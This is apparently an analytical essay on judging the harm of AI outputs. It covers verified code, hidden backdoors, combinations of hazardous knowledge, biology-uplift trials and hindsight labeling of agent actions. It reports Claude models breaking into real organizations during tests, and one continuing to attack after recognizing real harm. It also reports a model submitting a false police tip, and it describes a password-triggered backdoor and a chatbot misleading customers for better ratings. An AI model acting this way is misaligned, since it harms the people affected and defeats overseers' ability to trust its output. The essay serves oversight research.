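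Until recently such proofs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Each already had at least one fuzz test, a short program that passes an input to the library. The researchers turned these tests into specifications. Each specification requires the program to exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, not just those a fuzzer happens to try, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). The number of such inputs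 has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try them all. Claude wrote proofs for 239 of these tests, and the proof checker Rocq accepted them.

The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). While writing them, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the widely used library libexpat that let certain inputs cause writes past the end of a block of memory. It also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib follows the published standard for its format.

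The proofs apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design. They assume that each program uses a single thread, has all its library code built in, gets a fixed amount of memory, and runs on working hardware and a Linux system that behaves as modeled. They cover only the parts of each library that the fuzz tests reach. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the proof applies to the fixed version, so it doesn't help a hospital that still runs the old one.

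Recent work has begun to overcome some of these limits. Most servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux. Because the proof is about the compiled program, nobody has to trust that the compiler translated the source code into machine instructions correctly.

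Other proofs cover more than the absence of crashes. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove that the code library behind the messaging app Signal has several of the security properties it was designed to have. One is forward secrecy, which means an attacker who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. The checker can't verify that those 26,000 lines are right, so they are the lines a person has to read.

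A proof of this kind is the strongest label a judge can give code. It reduces the first factor in the formula to the chance that the specification, the model or the checker is wrong. Nobody could have proved that the heartbeat code never reads outside its own memory, and anyone who tried would have found the missing check years before an attacker could.

### Code that meets its specification and still does harm

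Suppose the company that ordered the folder-emptying program wants a proof too. It writes a specification with two parts. The first requires that, after the program runs, no file is left whose path (its full address on the disk) begins with the text in the setting. The second requires that every file whose path does not begin with that text is unchanged. The second part is meant to protect everything outside the folder.

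But if the setting is blank, every path on the disk begins with it. The first part then requires the program to delete every file, and the second part protects nothing. The program from the first section meets this specification for every possible setting, so an AI could prove it correct and the proof checker would rightly accept the proof, even though the program would wipe the disk on the hospital's machines.

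The company could add a rule that the setting must not be blank, but somebody might then enter the name of the shared drive. A list of permitted folders would be better, but one of those folders might contain logs that an auditor will need next spring. Each version of the specification rules out only the accidents that somebody has already thought of. No statement about files and folders covers the auditor's plans, so the judge still has to forecast later events.

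Specifications for real software also leave out a good deal. Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof checker Lean, describes how an AI rewrote zlib in Lean and proved it correct. The theorem is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing the result recovers the original data. This is worth knowing, but a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged, with a matching decompressor, would satisfy it too. The theorem also covers only files that the compressor produced, so it doesn't cover a small file from an attacker that expands until the disk is full.

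A specification can also be wrong. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) examines a cryptographic library that its developer, CE Labs, presents as formally verified. One step in the library expands a compressed number and should leave zero unchanged. According to Symbolic Software, the specification can turn 0 into 832 because somebody copied a rounding constant from the formula above. The program computes the step correctly, so a proof that it matches the specification should have failed. Symbolic Software reports that nobody noticed because the build system was set to accept that proof without checking it, while the documentation listed the module as verified.

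The two companies are in a bitter dispute, and this is one side's account, but it includes the faulty formulas and the build settings, which anyone can look up. CE Labs had written that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code, and the program was right where the specification was wrong. A judge given the label "formally verified" should run the checker and find out which parts it skips.

Finally, a verified program can still fail because of bugs in the software it runs on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the programmer kirancodes fuzzed a verified version of zlib and found a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need to run. The proof about zlib was sound but didn't cover the runtime. Fuzzing tests whatever is actually running, so it is worth doing even after somebody has proved a program correct.

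Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions. That seems right, and for labeling it moves the judge's work from reading programs to reading specifications. Specifications are usually much shorter, but the judge can't use a proof checker to find out whether they leave out something that matters.

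### When the producer knows more than the judge

A judge may lack not only facts about the future or about what people want, but also a fact about the output itself that its producer knows. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano called this the informed oversight problem. Arbital's *Informed oversight* illustrates it with a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. SHA-256, a standard example, turns any input into a 256-bit fingerprint.

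Suppose a judge wants fingerprints of inputs that begin with 111. The producer picks such an input, calculates its fingerprint and hands over only the fingerprint. The producer knows the output is good, but the judge sees 256 bits that look random and can't recover the input, even if the judge is far more intelligent than the producer. In this version, the producer can easily solve the problem by revealing the input so that the judge can repeat the calculation.

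Suppose the judge wants 256 bits that are *not* the fingerprint of any short input that begins with 111. An honest producer would choose them at random. A dishonest one could take the fingerprint of a forbidden input, and the result would look the same. Revealing that input would prove that the output is bad, but an honest producer has nothing to reveal that would prove its output is good.

The producer of the folder-emptying program could hide a back door in it by adding a line that wipes the disk if the setting's fingerprint matches a certain 256-bit value. If the producer made up that value at random, the line will practically never run. But if the producer calculated it from a secret password, anyone with the password can wipe the disk. The code is identical in both cases, so reviewers can't tell them apart, and fuzzing has no realistic chance of finding the password.

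A strict specification avoids this problem because it covers all inputs, including unknown ones. If the program must never delete anything outside one folder, the extra line makes a proof practically impossible, because at least one possible setting almost certainly matches. The judge would then reject both versions. If the value is random, this is a false alarm, but it does little harm because deleting the line removes nothing useful from the program.

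When nobody can write such a specification, Arbital discusses letting the judge see the producer's thought processes. This would give the judge the missing fact only if the judge understood how the producer thinks, which is hard when the producer is a neural network. It also wouldn't help with accidental flaws. The contributor who wrote the heartbeat code didn't know about the missing check, so a judge couldn't have learned of it from the contributor's thoughts.

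Research results can hide errors in much the same way, and they rarely come with a specification. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents that do safety research on the next generation of AI systems. Even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything, their results could add up to a convincing but false case that a dangerous system is safe, and a developer might then deploy it. Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' errors to be harder to find than those in human research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents that share training data may also repeat each other's errors, so ten studies that agree could be little better evidence than one. And some mistakes are unlike any that a person would make. An agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py" and so reveal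 to the model that it is being tested. The code itself could be correct, so a reviewer who read every line might still accept a meaningless result.

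## Labeling pieces of hazardous knowledge that are dangerous together

Hazardous knowledge may contain no flaw for a judge to look for, unlike a program with a missing check. The answers about microbes, powders and air flow can all be accurate, and they become dangerous only when one person has the whole set and wants to misuse it, so a judge has to assess them together.

### A secret in five shares

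Cryptography offers a harmless case in which this is exactly true. In 1979 Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret among several people so that a large enough group can recover it and a smaller group learns nothing. Suppose a company has five directors and wants any three of them to be able to open its safe. To keep the arithmetic small, the combination is a single number from 0 to 10, in this case 7, and all sums are modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The company draws two more numbers from 0 to 10 at random, happens to get 1 both times, and writes

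f(x) = 7 + 1·x + 1·x² (mod 11)

The first director gets f(1), the second gets f(2), and so on. Their shares are 9, 2, 8, 5 and 4.

Any three directors can work out the combination. The first three calculate 3 × 9 − 3 × 2 + 8 = 29, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11. If only the first two meet, they can calculate only 3 × 9 − 3 × 2 = 21 and still need to add the third share. That share could be any number from 0 to 10, and each gives a different combination, so all 11 combinations are as likely as they were before the two met.

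A judge who has to label each share separately can't get this right. Calling them all harmful means withholding even one or two shares, which reveal nothing, and calling them all harmless means releasing all five, which reveal the combination. Studying a share such as the number 9 more closely doesn't help, because a 9 could belong to any combination.

The judge could release 31 different sets of shares, of which 15 are harmless and 16 are harmful. Listing the ten groups of three is enough to label every set, because they are the smallest harmful sets and adding a share never makes a harmful set harmless. For real knowledge, though, the smallest harmful sets are hard to list. A hundred answers contain 161,700 groups of three and about 75 million groups of five, and the judge has no formula for finding the harmful ones.

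### When each piece reveals a little

Real pieces of knowledge usually reveal something by themselves, and the recipient usually knows something already. Suppose a newspaper is protecting an anonymous source at a company with 1,000 employees. One document shows that the source works in the Leeds office, which has 100 employees. Another shows that the source is one of the 50 employees who joined the company in the past year. Only two people fit both descriptions.

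What a piece adds depends on how much better the recipient can guess after seeing it. If y is the new piece and z is everything the recipient already has, then

added(y | z) = log₂ [ P(right guess | y, z) / P(right guess | z) ]

The result is in bits, and each bit doubles the chance of guessing right. In the safe example, the first two shares add 0 bits each, and the third adds log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits.

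Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, turn this idea into a general measure. They average over what the recipient might see, then take the largest gain over everything the recipient might want to guess, because a designer may not know what an attacker wants to learn. They also define a conditional version for a recipient who already has other information. A judge worried about one disaster can skip the search over targets and consider only the knowledge needed for it.

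Their choice of measure matters because mutual information, a more common measure, can rank leaks in the wrong order. It counts how many bits a recipient learns on average. Issa and colleagues repeat an example comparing two leaks, worked out here for a 64-bit password. The first leak reveals the whole password one time in eight and otherwise almost nothing. The second always reveals nine bits. By mutual information, the second leak is slightly worse, at 9 bits against about 8.2. But the first lets an attacker guess the password at least one time in eight, while the second leaves a chance of about one in 36 million billion. A judge who scores answers by how informative they are on average could make the same mistake, and worry more about a long, general answer than about a short one that occasionally gives an attacker everything they need.

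### The order in which pieces arrive

Together, the two documents about the newspaper's source raise a reader's chance of naming the right person from 0.1% to 50%. How much each one contributes depends on which the reader sees first.

| Order | First document adds | Second document adds |
|---|---|---|
| Office, then start date | 0.9 points (3.3 bits) | 49 points (5.6 bits) |
| Start date, then office | 1.9 points (4.3 bits) | 48 points (4.6 bits) |

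The harm formula subtracts one probability from another, so it measures harm in percentage points. Nearly all the measured harm therefore comes from whichever document is second. The same is true of the safe, where any share can be the one that completes a group of three.

The conditional figure is right for a judge deciding whether to release the next piece, because releasing the start date would add 49 points if the reader already knows the office. But the figure is a poor basis for blame and a poor label for training a detector. The start date would be labeled harmful in one training record and nearly harmless in another, with nothing in the document to explain the difference.

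A fairer way to divide the blame is the Shapley value, introduced by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, which averages each piece's contribution over every order in which the pieces could be added. The office then accounts for about 24 points and the start date for about 25, and each of the five shares in the safe example gets a fifth. The average is useful for an investigation, but a judge can't use it to decide what to release next, because the next reader is in one particular position, not an average one.

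An early piece can also be harmful before it reveals anything. Suppose a thief who has no shares has a one-in-ten chance of later getting exactly two from careless directors. With only those two, the thief could only guess, and would be right one time in 11. If someone gives the thief a different share today, getting those two later will be enough. Today's share adds 0 bits now, but it raises the chance of a theft by 0.1 × (1 − 1/11), or about nine points. The judge therefore has to forecast which pieces the recipient may get later, as with any other link in the causal chain.

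### Databases and classified documents

Database designers faced this problem decades ago. *Secure Databases* (1979) describes a user who has a set of known facts, perhaps from earlier queries, and a second set that the user must not learn. Each answer enlarges the first set, and security fails when the two sets overlap, so whether the next answer is safe depends on the earlier ones. For example, a company's total payrolls for March and April are each harmless alone, but if the only change between them was that one person joined, together they reveal that person's salary.

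In *NCSC Technical Report*, written for the US government's National Computer Security Center, Ashby, Jajodia and Smith use the term "aggregation problem" for cases where a collection of data needs more protection than any of its parts. *Double Blind Comparisons using Groups with Infeasible Inversion* (2011) describes two forms. In the first, many similar records become sensitive because there are so many of them. The standard example is the CIA's telephone directory, which is classified although a single entry matters little. In the second, different records become sensitive when they are combined. A personnel database might show that a service number belongs to a fighter pilot, and a medical database might show that the same person is four months pregnant. Together they reveal that a pilot can't currently fly combat missions.

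Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, allows US officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an "additional association or relationship" that the separate items don't reveal and that meets the usual standards for secrecy. The implementing rules let officials mark every paragraph of a document unclassified and the document as a whole secret. The document must then include instructions on when the paragraphs are classified together and when they aren't.

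This is a good approach to labeling AI outputs. A data set could label each answer "harmless", label a particular set of answers "harmful", and record which answers complete that set. A detector trained on those records would not have to learn that a textbook paragraph about powders is dangerous in itself. The approach is limited because a judge of AI outputs often sees only one piece, and the recipient may have found the others in a library. A classifying official, by contrast, has the whole compilation and can control who reads it.

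### What AI agents do with a sensitive combination

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, measured how well AI systems notice such combinations. They built 119 scenarios in which several AI agents each held one table of harmless facts. One table might link customer numbers to names, another customer numbers to purchases, and a third products to health conditions through insurance claims. An attacking agent questioned the others in turn and tried to infer something private, for example that a named customer was monitoring a possible heart problem. In matching benign scenarios, the combined facts revealed nothing sensitive, and the agents were supposed to answer.

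The table gives the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker failed completely, followed by the percentage of benign scenarios in which the questioner got the right answer.

| Defense | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about its own table only | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Also has a list of sensitive combinations | 35.8 / 76.4 | 33.7 / 67.3 | 75.9 / 64.4 |
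| Also has the list and past queries | 29.8 / 64.4 | 39.1 / 73.9 | 92.1 / 64.0 |
| Also estimates what the questioner knows | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Agents pool their histories, and any one can refuse | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

In the first row, the two figures for Qwen add up to exactly 100, as do the two for Gemini. An agent that refused at random would get the same total at any refusal rate, so these agents were no better than chance at telling a sensitive combination from a benign one. We would expect this of a judge who sees only one share.

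Access to past queries helped only a model that could use them. It raised GPT-5's blocking rate from 75.9% to 92.1% with almost no drop in benign success, but lowered Qwen's blocking rate from 35.8% to 29.8%. Asking the agents to estimate what the questioner already knew (z in the formula above) helped all three models a great deal, but it lowered benign success for Qwen and Gemini by more than ten points compared with the first row.

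Pooling histories recovered that loss, and Patil and colleagues consider it the best balanced of their defenses. The evidence that pooling itself was responsible is weaker. When a single Qwen agent voted several times and refused if any vote was a refusal, it did about as well overall as the pooled agents, with more blocking and fewer answers to benign queries. For GPT-5, the list and past queries worked slightly better than pooling.

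The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan, an advantage that real attackers may lack. The defenders had a larger advantage, because all but the simplest defense included a list of the facts that were sensitive together, and no complete list of this kind exists for hazardous knowledge.

### The H5N1 papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity faced the same kind of judgment in 2011, when the US government asked it to review two papers submitted to *Science* and *Nature*. The research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for people in influenza research. In December the board unanimously advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let somebody repeat the work.

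At the end of March 2012 the board considered revised versions of the two papers and reversed itself. It voted 18 to 0 for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The board said the revised papers did not seem to contain information that would immediately enable misuse. It also cited new evidence that knowledge of the mutations could help countries watch for dangerous strains, and the need for countries to keep sharing influenza data. Officials had found no practical way to give the missing details only to the scientists who needed them. The journals published the papers that spring and summer.

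Only the first reason is about how harmful the papers were. The others are about the benefits of publishing and the difficulty of the alternative, so they are relevant to the decision to release but not to the label. A judge should record the label and the release decision separately so that later readers don't assume the papers were harmless because they were published.

The votes also give a rough idea of how far experts agree on labels for dual-use work, which could help or harm. With a split of 12 to 6, two board members picked at random would agree about 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected from random votes. The earlier unanimous vote isn't very reassuring either, because the board gave different advice about four months later, though partly because of the revisions and new evidence. A data set that recorded only the majority's verdict would not show how close the vote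 was. Nobody is known to have used the papers in an attack since, but that would also be the most likely outcome if the risk was one in a hundred.

### From information to laboratory work

Even a complete set of answers causes harm only if someone acts on it. The harm formula must therefore include the probability that a recipient who has the information can carry out the work. In 2026, researchers published the first large trial relevant to this probability.

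*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose a harmless virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading AI models, with the models' safety classifiers turned off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

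Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

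The main comparison doesn't rule out a substantial effect. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, points out that the chance of completing all three tasks is the product of the chances for each, so one or two lucky participants could swing the result. If each task had a 40% chance of success, for example, the chance of completing all three would be only 6.4%. The trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Before the results were in, experts and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it. Both predictions were far too high, which is a reason for judges to be cautious about asking experts for such probabilities.

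Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and found that poor choices of materials and method had held the novices back, not just a lack of hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't convey in text. In one task, participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting bench work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, and 12 of them (21%) succeeded. But many had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked. The success rate at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41%. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

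The missing link was therefore partly information, which better models can supply. The trial is good evidence about mid-2025 models but weak evidence about current ones. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so it covers only the middle of the chain. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), arguing that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, which would make inexperience a poor safeguard.

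AI helps novices much more with biology problems on a computer than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices hard biology problems from eight test sets. They report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. That figure seems to compare odds, because accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. The novices with AI beat experts on three of four tests, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study also had a looser design than the laboratory trial, because the researchers randomly assigned the 47 people who did the programming tasks, but had the ten who did the written tasks alternate between working with and without AI.

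*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the two studies and suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. If so, a judge who estimates harm from test scores will overestimate how likely an answer is to be put to use. This gap between digital and physical help may not last. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared how well the developer's new model, Beam, and a rival's model helped novices plan physical work. Beam helped less, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection is now starting laboratory trials for more capable models.

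### History, topic or recipient

A judge who receives one request at a time has three ways to take account of the rest of the set.

Keeping a history is the most direct approach, because it lets the judge see part of what the recipient already has. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account that a buyer in Russia used to obtain goods for military customers. The individual requests for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers looked mundane, but the account as a whole showed the purpose. However, covering a two-year horizon means storing two years of private conversations from everyone, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. Some business customers pay for a service that keeps no records. The stored histories would also attract thieves and would still omit whatever the recipient had read elsewhere.

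A judge that goes by topic doesn't need any history, because it refuses everything in a dangerous area. This treats every piece of the hazardous knowledge as harmful, so nearly all the refusals would be false alarms, and some of the refused answers can be found in any library. With a narrower topic, the judge refuses less but misses more. Anthropic designed one of its classifiers to keep novices from making known biological weapons, and that classifier let through most of two projects on new toxins, which could have led to painkillers or to poisons. The company has since restricted a wide range of dual-use biology questions on its recent models, which obviously makes them less useful to ordinary biologists.

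Judging by recipient means checking who is asking. In another of Anthropic's cases, a grant application proposed altering a virus in ways that might help to develop vaccines or might make the virus more dangerous. The classifier had already blocked the requests, and the company investigated further partly because the work was planned for a military research institute. Anthropic concludes that programs for trusted users are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. Such programs require users to give up their anonymity, and they tend to shut out students, independent researchers and scientists at institutions the developer doesn't know. Credentials also don't prove what the research is for. The Soviet Union's biological weapons program employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive research.

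A developer can reduce these drawbacks by combining the three methods. It could use topic only to select the few areas where a complete set of pieces would be catastrophic, keep histories only for requests in those areas, and let verified researchers ask about them freely. Most users would then keep their privacy and still get answers. The developer would still have to choose these areas in advance, and it would miss any dangerous combination that nobody had thought of.

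## Labeling actions and advice from their later outcomes

Once an action has done harm, a judge can label it harmful even if nobody foresaw the harm. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to get a data-analysis project running on a company server. The project needs a newer version of Python than the server has, so the agent upgrades the server's shared copy. The project runs, and a judge who reads the agent's log that afternoon labels the upgrade harmless.

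The company's billing service uses the same copy of Python. It keeps working for the rest of the week because it loaded the old version into memory when it started. On Sunday night an administrator restarts the server. The billing service starts on the new version, can't find a library that nobody has installed for that version, and stops.

A judge who looks at the case on Monday no longer has to guess which other programs use the server's Python or when somebody will restart the server. They still have to show that the upgrade caused the failure, because the restart or another change over the weekend could have caused it instead.

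### Replaying the sequence

The judge needs a record of the whole sequence to give a reliable hindsight label. The agent's own log ends when the project runs, so the company also has to keep a snapshot of the server from before the agent started and a record of what happened on it afterwards, including the restart. Somebody then has to notice the harm and trace it back to that record. The judge picks the step that seems most likely to have caused the harm, restores the snapshot on a spare machine, and runs the sequence again with that step changed. If the billing service keeps running through Sunday night, the step was a cause of the failure.

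The judge's replacement for the step is the baseline in the harm formula. If the agent refuses the task in the replay, the billing service keeps working but the project never runs. If the agent installs the newer Python in a separate folder that only the project uses, both the service and the project work. Both replays show that the upgrade did the damage, but the second is more useful for training because it also shows what the agent should have done.

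The restart passes the same test, since the billing service would have kept running without it. But administrators restart servers routinely. If the judge imagines the restart happening the following Sunday instead, the service still fails, only a week later, whereas without the upgrade it keeps running after a restart on any date.

The steps after the changed one are harder to replay because the recorded commands may no longer make sense. The agent then has to choose new ones, and it may choose differently each time, so the judge needs many replays. Suppose the billing service fails in all 20 replays with the original step and in three of 20 with the changed step, because in those three the agent upgrades the shared Python a few steps later anyway. The original step raised the chance of failure from about 15% to about 100%, so its harm is about 0.85. If the service had failed in 18 of the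 20 changed replays, the step would have mattered little. In that case, the judge should label the whole sequence and ask why the agent keeps choosing to upgrade.

Anthropic ran a similar replay after Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations during four cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic then edited one transcript to include stronger signs that the systems were real. In the replay, Claude Mythos 5 recognized that real harm was more likely but went on attacking anyway. The misleading instructions therefore can't fully explain the behavior, at least in that transcript.

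A company can copy a server or a transcript and run it again, but it has to simulate any people the replay involves, such as the auditor who needs the deleted logs or the employee who steals once the logs are gone.

### Finding the step that caused the failure

The judge needs to identify a possible cause before replaying anything. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models can do this. They collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together on a question, such as one that requires searching the web and reading files. Their dataset, Who&When, has 184 failures, each labeled with the agent responsible, the step where it made the decisive mistake, and the reason.

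A mistake is decisive under their definition if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and the earliest such mistake gets the label. The definition also adjusts the later actions "to ensure correctness", which can give odd results if taken literally. Suppose the agent on the company's server misread an unimportant file at step 3 and upgraded Python at step 7. If the judge corrects step 3 and then makes every later step correct, the upgrade never happens and the billing service keeps running. Step 3 then counts as decisive, and it gets the label because it came before step 7. A replay that changes one step and leaves the agent free to make its other mistakes avoids this problem.

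Three experts labeled the failures by studying the logs, sometimes visiting the websites an agent had visited to see whether it had missed something. This took about 84 hours in total, or nearly half an hour per failure. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and they settled those cases by discussion. Nobody confirmed the labels by replay, so the "correct" answers in the dataset are expert opinions.

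Zhang and colleagues then had OpenAI's GPT-4o try the same task by reading the whole log at once, by reading one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake, and by repeatedly deciding which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading everything at once worked best for naming the responsible agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading one step at a time worked best for finding the step, but its average accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with about 11.6% for random guessing.

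Accuracy depends heavily on the length of the log and on whether the model has the right answer to the original question, which the averages don't show. The table gives the percentage of failures for which GPT-4o found the exact step.

| Method | Up to 10 steps, answer hidden | Up to 10 steps, answer given | 5 to 130 steps, answer hidden | 5 to 130 steps, answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1 | 19.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
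| Whole log at once | 13.5 | 12.5 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| One step at a time | 15.3 | 25.5 | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| Repeated halving | 16.6 | 24.0 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

On the short logs, all three methods did worse than guessing when the model didn't have the answer. On the longest logs, with 93 steps or more, accuracy fell to nearly zero for every method. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which reason at length before they answer, did not do consistently better than GPT-4o.

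These models are old, and a current one would very likely score higher. However, the task was also easier than tracing delayed harm. Every failure was a wrong answer at the end of a single log, while the step that eventually causes a hospital's drive to be wiped may be in a log that another company wrote two years earlier.

A judge can also be useful without identifying the exact step. On the longer logs, the method that read everything at once came within five steps of the right one 43% of the time. That leaves up to 11 candidate steps, and replaying each one 20 times takes up to 220 runs, which is easy to do on a copied server. The models were also better at finding patterns than at judging single cases. All three methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive mistakes most often across the longer logs, so a developer could learn which component to fix without a reliable label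 for any one failure.

### A false tip to the police

Labeling an action from its later outcomes depends on somebody noticing the harm, which can take months even when the action takes seconds. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It falsely claimed to remember someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model to make up example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carry them out. Hutchinson's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

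Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, after 72 days, and told the police on October 7, after 81 days. Until then, the police had the tip in their records but had no reason to think an AI had written it. Before September 28, Anthropic had the means to see that the tip was false but had not found it. Neither could have labeled the action without the other's information or a search of its own records.

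The cybersecurity incidents show the same kind of delay. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. In August, while gathering transcripts for the outside evaluator METR, it noticed a set that the first search had missed and found a fourth break-in, which dated from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, which it could do only because it had kept them. It had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious and found no other case as serious.

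A developer that collects hindsight labels has to stop waiting for outcomes at some point. If it closes each case after 60 days, and only half of all harms come to light by then, it will label half of the harmful actions harmless. Doubling the measured rate of harm corrects the total but doesn't reveal which labels are wrong. The estimate that half of harms appear within 60 days is also based only on harms that somebody eventually noticed.

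The tip did almost no harm, which raises a second problem. The website marked it as spam, for reasons police officials haven't explained, and no homicide detective ever saw it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar cases as minimal, which seems fair. But a judge who looked only at the outcome would label the tip harmless, and a model trained on that label would learn that inventing a witness statement is acceptable. If the tip had reached a detective, it could have wasted days of work or cast suspicion on an innocent person.

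A real outcome is only one of the many futures that the harm formula averages over. Across many similar cases, the effects of chance average out. If developers label 10,000 log deletions by what happened and three turn out to be harmful, a detector that sees only the command can learn from those labels that the chance of harm is about three in 10,000, so nobody has to know that figure in advance. A single police tip has only one outcome, so the judge should instead estimate how often the spam filter would have failed.

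### Showing the judge a simulated outcome

Simulation avoids the wait and avoids exposing real people to bad outcomes just to get a label. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on advice, aiming to fix a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method of training chatbots. In RLHF, people compare a chatbot's answers, and developers train it to give the kind they prefer. People usually judge the answers right after reading them, so their ratings include a guess about how things will turn out. A chatbot can therefore earn a better rating either by giving better advice or by making people more optimistic about bad advice.

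Liang and colleagues express the difference with two definitions, which in simplified notation are:

foresight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = E[U(s, z)], with s drawn from W

Here s is the state of the world, such as which televisions in a shop have 8K resolution, and z is the user's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is how well things are expected to go for the user from then on, judged by the user's preferences, if the world is in state s and the user acts on z. E means the average over the possible values of s. The definitions differ only in the source of s, which is b (the user's own beliefs, as shaped by the conversation) for foresight value and W (the AI's world model) for hindsight value.

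Suppose a customer needs an 8K television. Buying one is worth 1 to them, buying a set without 8K is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The chatbot praises a set that probably lacks 8K, and the customer now thinks there is a 95% chance that the set has it. The foresight value of the conversation is 0.95 − 0.05, or 0.9. If the world model puts the chance at 10%, the hindsight value is 0.1 − 0.9, or −0.8. An honest chatbot would have persuaded the customer to buy nothing, for a value of 0. The misleading answer therefore gets a higher immediate rating than the honest one but a lower hindsight rating.

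Liang and colleagues trained two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to give advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each conversation covered three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot had access to all the features, but the user had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the user, the purchase decision and its result, then chose which of two conversations the user would prefer. For each kind of advice, the researchers collected 10,000 of these preferences for training and 1,000 for validation. In one version the simulated user gave its preference right after the conversation, and in the other it first received information about whether the chosen option met its requirement.

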